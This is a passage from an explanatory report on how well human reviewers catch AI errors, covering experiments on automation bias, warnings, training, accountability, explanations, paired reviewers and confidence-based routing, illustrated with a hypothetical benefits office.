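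Some participants read that similar systems had made errors and that they must check all the relevant information before deciding. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. But the number of suitable applicants they chose, out of five, did not differ significantly from the control group's in either the first task (4.39 compared with 4.10) or the second (4.39 compared with 4.46).

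The control group already got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants (r = 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second), so checking may still help. But the experiment didn't assign how many pages people opened, and careful people might both open more pages and judge better.

The score can't show whether the warning reduced overreliance or underreliance. Everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, so each unsuitable one they picked took the place of a suitable one.

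The warned group also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. Part of that scale covered whether they had considered all the information, so some of the increase only reflects the extra checking. The higher ratings could still cause trouble in an office, because a reviewer who feels more confident without being more accurate has less reason to ask a colleague for help.

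Kupfer and colleagues also showed half the participants one overall score for each applicant, and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants who saw separate ratings spent longer on the overview page but did not make better choices.

### Teaching people about automation bias

Briefly teaching reviewers about the mistakes they are likely to make has worked better than telling them to check. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka trained 144 students in one of three ways before they used the flight simulator, some alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. The third group learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, how errors of omission and commission happen, and how to prevent them. In the simulator, the aid then gave everyone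 six false instructions and failed to announce six events.

| Training | False instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| Lesson about automation bias | 2.59 |

The lesson cut the share of false instructions that students followed from 64 to 43 percent. Neither ordering students to check nor adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had a significant effect. One likely reason is that a prompt that applies to every instruction doesn't help students pick out the ones that need checking. Warning labels under every chatbot answer have the same weakness.

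None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A false instruction gives a trained person something to compare with the gauges. When the aid gives no alert, they have to remember to look without a cue, as the radiologists in Taib's experiment had to when the software missed a cancer. A lesson like this one probably won't solve the problem for an employer whose AI mostly fails by overlooking things.

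Skitka doesn't report whether the trained students also ignored more correct instructions. The gauges and map were always right, so any student who checked them could have rejected the false instructions and still followed the correct ones. The students used the simulator straight after the lesson, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit lasted.

Another way to train reviewers is to let them see the system fail. Kupfer and colleagues cite two studies in which people who had encountered an aid's errors checked it more afterwards. Vicente and Matute cite others in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed less of its advice, but they note that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. Dietvorst's forecasters are an example. Trainers can reduce that risk by showing errors in realistic proportion to correct outputs, and by showing the evidence that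 would have exposed each error. Trainees who learn that the system misreads overtime payments, for example, know where to look for errors instead of just being suspicious of the system.

### Holding reviewers accountable

Simply telling people that they are responsible for a decision seems to achieve little, even though expecting to justify it gives them a reason to examine it more closely. A third group in Kupfer's experiment read that European data protection law obliged them to check the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better.

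Whether accountability helps may depend on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students in a flight simulator that they would have to justify different parts of their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Those accountable for other things, such as responding quickly, did not. A benefits office that asks its officers to explain their backlog but never their decisions may therefore not reduce these errors.

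Kupfer and colleagues cite research with similar findings: people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. An office could apply this by having a supervisor pick a few files each week and ask the officer which documents they compared.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, except when the experimenters had made them accountable. Accountability may help most when the aid is unreliable. But the sample was small, and students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time would have seen errors often.

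Imposing accountability on professional pilots had less effect. Mosier and colleagues found that it did not significantly change their performance in a simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but because the experiment had not created that feeling, they may simply have been more careful pilots.

One-sided accountability could also increase underreliance. If an officer must explain every wrong payment to a manager but never hears about valid claims they refused, their safest course is to refuse anything doubtful, whether or not the AI is right. Reviewers need to answer for both kinds of mistake, but none of these experiments tested whether that works.

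### Making people think before they see the answer

Warnings, lessons and accountability all rely on reviewers to think harder on their own. Cognitive forcing changes the procedure and is meant to make reviewers consider the evidence before the AI's answer can influence them, for example by hiding that answer until they have given their own or until some time has passed.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Participants least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most, so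 an organisation that picks its software by user satisfaction may choose the version whose users catch the fewest errors.

The benefit was larger for people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking. This is probably because a pause or an empty answer box gives people a chance to work through the problem but doesn't force them to. Those who don't enjoy thinking can still type a guess, look at the AI's answer and switch to it.

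Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people with a lower need for cognition rely on AI too much. If so, forcing helps least the people who most need help. Suppose one reviewer accepts 30 percent of wrong outputs and another accepts 50 percent. If forcing prevents 40 percent of the first reviewer's mistakes and 10 percent of the second's, their rates fall to 18 and 45 percent. The average falls from 40 to 31.5 percent, which looks like a success even though the second reviewer still accepts nearly half of the wrong outputs.

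An office could try to close that gap by asking reviewers for a detail they can get only by looking at the case documents. For example, a benefits officer might have to enter the basic wage from the payslip before seeing the recommendation. The software could check that number against the file, but it can't check whether a first opinion was considered or guessed. This is a reasonable extension of the experiment, which didn't test it.

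Forcing also has a drawback when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, because people may then stick to their own wrong answers. It does not always reduce overreliance either, since forming an opinion first hardly helped the Milan radiologists.

Milder interruptions are also common. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest extra clicks, disclaimers and statements of the model's limitations. Skitka's "Verify" prompt is a reason to test such measures before relying on them.

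### Explaining the AI's answer

Developers often add explanations in the hope that reviewers will spot faulty reasoning. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't improve users' accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

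People may also misjudge how explanations affect them. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, reports a study in which participants said they relied more on an AI's advice when it came with more explanation, but their decisions showed no such increase. An organisation that only surveyed them would have wrongly concluded that the explanations had changed how they worked.

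Explanations did change the Israeli soldiers' decisions. Shereshevsky reports that their preference for human sources disappeared once they had more detailed information. The explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations of algorithmic recommendations", according to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*.

*Black Box Warfare* provides good evidence that explanations can reduce aversion to AI, but it doesn't show that the soldiers made better decisions. The explanations fixed a real problem if soldiers had been rejecting sound recommendations merely because a machine produced them. But they may have weakened a safeguard if the soldiers' reluctance had been stopping some bad strikes, and both effects could occur in the same unit.

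Whether an explanation helps probably depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. Consider two explanations for refusing a benefits claim:

"The claimant's income is above the limit."

"The claimant's income is $2,400 a month, from the March payslip, which includes $600 of overtime."

The first explanation gives the officer a reason to agree but no way to test it. The second lets the officer see the mistake and shows which document would confirm it. It would also help the officer accept a correct refusal quickly. Romeo and Conti likewise recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the answer independently. However, an AI can misstate its own evidence, so the officer still has to open the payslip.

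### Letting people adjust the output

If reviewers reject too many correct outputs, warnings and forced pauses could make the problem worse. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried giving people some control over the model. Participants faced the same choice as in the researchers' earlier experiments, but some could slightly change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

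People who could adjust the forecasts chose the model much more often and forecast better as a result. How much they could adjust made little difference, which suggests they mainly wanted some say in the outcome. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied and more willing to use the model again.

If a person can move a forecast by no more than five points, a bad hunch can't make it more than five points worse, but they also can't correct a forecast that is wrong by thirty. This limit is acceptable when the model is reliably better than the person and its errors are moderate, but it defeats the purpose of review when the reviewer is there to catch occasional disastrous errors.

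Many reviewers also have little to adjust. An officer can amend an estimate of someone's income, but can't slightly change a decision to refuse a claim. Reviewers who are already free to overrule the system have more control than Dietvorst's participants did, so letting them make small adjustments may not reassure them further. Allowing small adjustments looks most useful for experts who dislike a numerical forecast that outperforms them, like the national security forecasters in Logg's experiment.

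### Fitting the help to the reviewer

Some people accept too much of what AI tells them and others reject too much, so it would make sense to warn the first group and reassure the second. Researchers have made some early attempts at this. In 2024, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help, sometimes under time pressure. How much a person overrelied on the AI was a key predictor of how they used each kind of help, which suggests that software could use that measure to decide what to show them.

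Ibrahim and colleagues describe explanations that change with the AI's confidence, showing people the case for other answers only when the AI is unsure. The National Intelligence University suggests letting people choose how much explanation they get. That would be simple to build, but a reviewer who accepts every AI output may choose to see no explanation.

Measuring overreliance alone isn't enough to choose the right help. Suppose that two officers each accept 40 percent of wrong outputs, and that one rejects 2 percent of right outputs while the other rejects 30 percent:

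| Officer | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Second | 40% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A warning might be enough for an officer who can tell good outputs from bad ones but is too reluctant to reject them. If an officer already rejects plenty of outputs, often the wrong ones, a warning would mostly lead to more mistaken rejections. That officer needs to learn the rules or see better evidence on the screen.

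The measurements are also too imprecise for fine distinctions. If each reviewer were tested on 20 seeded errors, and ability varied as much as in the earlier hiring example, sorting reviewers into a better and a worse half would put about one in five in the wrong half. With 100 errors, it would still misplace about one in ten. An office could safely give everyone the lesson about automation bias and reserve stronger measures for reviewers who do poorly on several tests.

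### Caution or discernment

A measure can improve discernment only if it leads reviewers to find better evidence about the particular output or make better use of the evidence they have. A general warning doesn't show which outputs are wrong, but it can still help if it makes reviewers look at evidence that settles the question, such as the cell colours in Vicente and Matute's study. When looking again may not settle the question, as with a blurred scan or a disputed rule, the same warning is more likely just to make reviewers reject more outputs.

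| Measure | Effect on the rejection threshold | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Lowers it | Improved in two experiments and not in a third |
| Lesson about automation bias | Probably lowers it | Unknown, because Skitka didn't count right instructions rejected |
| Accountability | Depends on which mistakes the reviewer must answer for | Promising when people answer for accuracy |
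| Own answer or delay first | Probably lowers it | Likely to improve for people who use the time to think |
| Explanation that only justifies the answer | Can raise it | Little or none |
| Explanation that points to checkable evidence | No clear direction | Should improve, if reviewers check the evidence |
| Small adjustments to a forecast | Raises it | None expected |

Several entries in the table are inferences from how the measure works, because few experiments report both kinds of mistake. The evidence for combining pay with feedback, which improved discernment in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, is stronger than for most other measures in the table. An organisation can fill in the missing entries for its own work by giving a measure to a random half of its reviewers and running the same seeded-error test on everyone.

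## Putting a review arrangement together and testing it

Even a well-trained reviewer misses some errors, so organisations often add a second reviewer. This helps less if the two miss the same errors.

### One, two and three reviewers

Consider a benefits office whose AI system produces 10,000 recommendations a month, 100 of them seriously wrong. (All the office's figures in this section are illustrative.) One reviewer looks at each recommendation, catches 60 percent of the serious errors and lets 40 through. A second reviewer with the same catch rate then checks everything, and the office stops any recommendation that either of them rejects. If the two miss errors independently:

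errors let through = 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16

A third reviewer would cut this to about six. Cymek (2024) does a similar calculation in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* but warns that people who double-check each other's work are rarely independent.

One reason is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the office's errors are plain, such as a missing digit, and each reviewer catches 90 percent of them. The other half are convincing, such as overtime treated as regular income, and each reviewer catches 30 percent. One reviewer still catches 60 percent overall, but two let through:

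convincing errors: 50 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5

plain errors: 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5

That makes 25, and a third reviewer would still leave 17, nearly all of them convincing.

Extra reviewers also reject more correct recommendations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, independently of the others, one reviewer rejects 495 a month, two reject 965 between them and three reject 1,412. The third reviewer therefore stops eight more errors but also adds 447 wrong rejections.

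The office could avoid most of those wrong rejections by having three reviewers vote, which would leave only about 72. But two reviewers would then have to spot the same convincing error to stop it, and 41 errors would get through, one more than with a single reviewer.

### Reviewers who trust alike

Shared attitudes increase the overlap. Suppose half of the office's reviewers are trusting. They catch 10 percent of convincing errors and 85 percent of plain ones, and reject 2 percent of correct recommendations. The sceptical half catch 50 and 95 percent and reject 8 percent. The averages are the same as before, but the pairs differ widely:

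| Pair | Serious errors let through | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two trusting reviewers | 42 | 392 |
| Two sceptical reviewers | 13 | 1,521 |
| One of each | 23 | 974 |

If the office pairs people with similar rejection thresholds, an average of 27 errors get through. Mixed pairs let 23 through and wrongly reject almost the same number of correct recommendations as similar pairs do. Mixing thresholds is therefore worth doing, mainly because it avoids pairing two trusting people. These figures come only from arithmetic, though, and none of the studies in this section tested pairs chosen this way.

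### Whether the second reviewer should see the first one's verdict

Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Those working alone found 40 percent of the letters. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71 percent between them, close to the 73 percent expected from their individual rates if they missed letters independently. Double-checking worked well here, perhaps because a hidden letter can't mislead people the way a plausible recommendation can.

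In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a partner. This partner was very reliable until the last quarter of the task, then missed everything. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. In the last quarter, they found about three of the nine letters and the first inspectors found four, a difference that could be due to chance. They also raised far fewer false alarms. Overall, pairs did about as well as in the first experiment.

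Seeing the first checker's verdict harmed performance more in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less and found fewer faults. Cymek also cites two aviation studies in which two-person teams caught no more autopilot failures than one person did.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second is an easy precaution, and it matters most when reviewers are busy. The EDPS notes that showing the verdict lets the second reviewer check the first one's reasoning and hold them accountable. An office could get both benefits by revealing the first verdict after the second reviewer has recorded their own.

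### What reviewers see first

Two reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts may still both see the AI's, which can give them the same blind spots. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three people as the group's verdict.

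Groups working without AI help correctly answered 36.7 percent of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Groups who saw three possible answers from the model, each with a short rationale, correctly answered only 20.6 percent. The groups with help did better than those without it on questions the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5 percent without help and 61.7 percent with it). An office that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

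Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that fact-checkers relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Fact-checkers trusted the assistant more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This is another reason to have officers read the payslip before they see the recommendation.

### Independent judgements and a tie-breaker

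The office could also hide the AI's answer from reviewers. Berger and colleagues tested a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. On their ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

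However, the method did 11.9 points worse on the cases the AI got wrong. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. The method gained accuracy because tie-breakers sided with the AI much more often when it was right. It is a good way to get more answers right overall, but a poor choice for an office mainly worried about the AI's mistakes.

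It can even do worse than the AI alone. Suppose that every recommendation is either to grant or refuse a claim, that the office's people are right 90 percent of the time working alone, and that everyone's mistakes are independent:

AI errors left in place: 100 − (100 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 19

correct AI answers overturned: 9,900 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 99

The office would end up with 118 wrong decisions instead of the AI's 100.

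Results are better when the tie-breaker is skilled. In Berger's data, the weakest third of people did 17 points better than with AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but about one point worse when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were. An office can reserve its best reviewers for tie-breaking, since only disputed cases reach that stage, but it needs enough test results to know who those reviewers are.

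### Choosing which outputs people review

People and AI make different mistakes, so an office could in principle send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. In Shi's data, the model was right on 65.3 percent of questions and unaided groups on 62.5 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 percent.

Nobody has found a dependable way to know when to use a person's judgment instead of the AI's. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide whose fact-checking rating to keep, and the results beat both people and AI working alone. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help, and even with the best-performing rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that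 people can correct relatively few of the AI's answers, and that the main difficulty is identifying which ones.

Confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In Shi's study, a right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 73 percent of the time. If the office's scores were equally good and followed bell curves, the least confident fifth of recommendations would contain about half the errors.

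An office that reviewed only that fifth would therefore miss the other half. One that reviewed everything once could use the scores to decide what gets a second look, which would provide about half the benefit of a second reviewer for a fifth of the work. The benefit would be smaller if, as seems likely, the AI was most confident about the convincing errors.

### Checks that don't depend on suspicion

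Some checks work whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. For example, software could read the basic wage from every payslip and compare it with the income in the recommendation. Suppose such a check catches 60 percent of the office's errors, whether convincing or plain. Together with one reviewer, it would leave 16 errors, fewer than three reviewers would.

The table compares the changes the office could make:

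| Arrangement | Serious errors let through, out of 100 | Extra human reviews a month |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | None |
| One reviewer, hired by questionnaire | 36 | None |
| One reviewer, hired by a test of the work | 30 | None |
| Second reviewer for the least confident fifth | 32 | 2,000 |
| Second reviewer for everything | 25 | 10,000 |
| Second and third reviewers for everything | 17 | 20,000 |
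| One reviewer and an automatic check | 16 | None |

The hiring figures use the earlier estimates, including the optimistic one for questionnaires. The table leaves out feedback and the order in which reviewers see information, because the experiments on them used AI that was wrong far more than 1 percent of the time. Both are still worth trying because they take little effort.

The automatic check does best only because its misses are unrelated to the reviewer's. A second AI model's misses might not be unrelated. In Shi's data, the errors of two AI models correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a model and a group of people. A check against a document or database is more likely to be independent, since it doesn't involve judging the same text again.

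A good automatic check may leave reviewers with little to add. In Anthropic's test, the human testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

### When human review adds nothing

The largest body of evidence on this question compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

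When people were better than the AI at the task, combining the two gave better results than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the pattern:

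| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That fits both tasks, though they didn't test it.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results). AI agents did most of that analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which might have suggested improvement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a medical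 diagnosis experiment in which doctors scored 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

The experiments may underestimate what reviewers could achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten told participants whether they had been right. People who got both explanations and feedback tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = 0.30), although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss. People who got only explanations did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

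These averages also give all mistakes equal weight. The office's single reviewer stops 60 serious errors and wrongly rejects 495 correct recommendations. If each rejection reversed the decision, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 535. Review would then be worthwhile only if a serious error did more than about eight times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That is unlikely when the two mistakes are wrongly granting and wrongly refusing the same benefit.

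Human review therefore adds nothing to accuracy when the AI is better than the reviewer, the reviewer has no evidence or check that the AI lacks, and the reviewer's verdict is final. These conditions will become more common as AI improves. Review can still help if the reviewer's rejection leads to a phone call to the employer instead of reversing the decision. Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. In the 2026 analysis, they did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

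### What an assessor should ask for

An auditor, regulator or customer will often hear that "a human checks it". The office in the example could support that claim with five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How to get it | What the office might show |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded errors, both plain and convincing | 60 of 100 caught, so probably between 50 and 69 percent |
| False rejections | Correct outputs in the same test | 5 percent, or 495 a month |
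| Real error frequency | Thorough checks of a random sample of outputs | 5 wrong out of 500, so probably between 43 and 232 a month |
| Workload | Outputs per reviewer and minutes per output | 500 hours a month at three minutes each, or just over three full-time staff |
| Power to override | Records of what happened after each rejection | How many of the 555 rejections managers reversed, and why |

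The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. If we combine the extremes of the first and third rows, between 13 and 116 serious errors get through each month. An assessor who finds this range too wide should ask for a larger test, and for separate catch rates for plain and convincing errors.

The random sample should come from outputs that nobody has reviewed yet, or it will leave out the errors that reviewers caught. The EDPS recommends making sure such samples represent different groups of people, and checking more of the cases that are risky or where the system's confidence is low. An office that checks more of these cases has to correct for that when estimating the overall error rate.

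How often reviewers agree with the system doesn't show how well they catch its errors, so it can't replace this evidence. The EDPS cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. The reviewer in the example agrees with the AI about 94 percent of the time, but someone who rejected one recommendation in 18 at random would agree just as often and catch almost none of the AI's errors.

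An office needs to test its own staff on its own system rather than rely on published catch rates, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. It should repeat the test whenever the AI model changes, because the new model may make different mistakes.

The records of rejections matter because a seeded-error test shows whether reviewers notice errors, but not whether those errors are then stopped. If managers reversed a third of the office's justified rejections, a reviewer who caught 60 errors would stop only 40. The EDPS warns that reviewers may also let a doubtful output through because they fear the consequences of rejecting it if the system turns out to be right.
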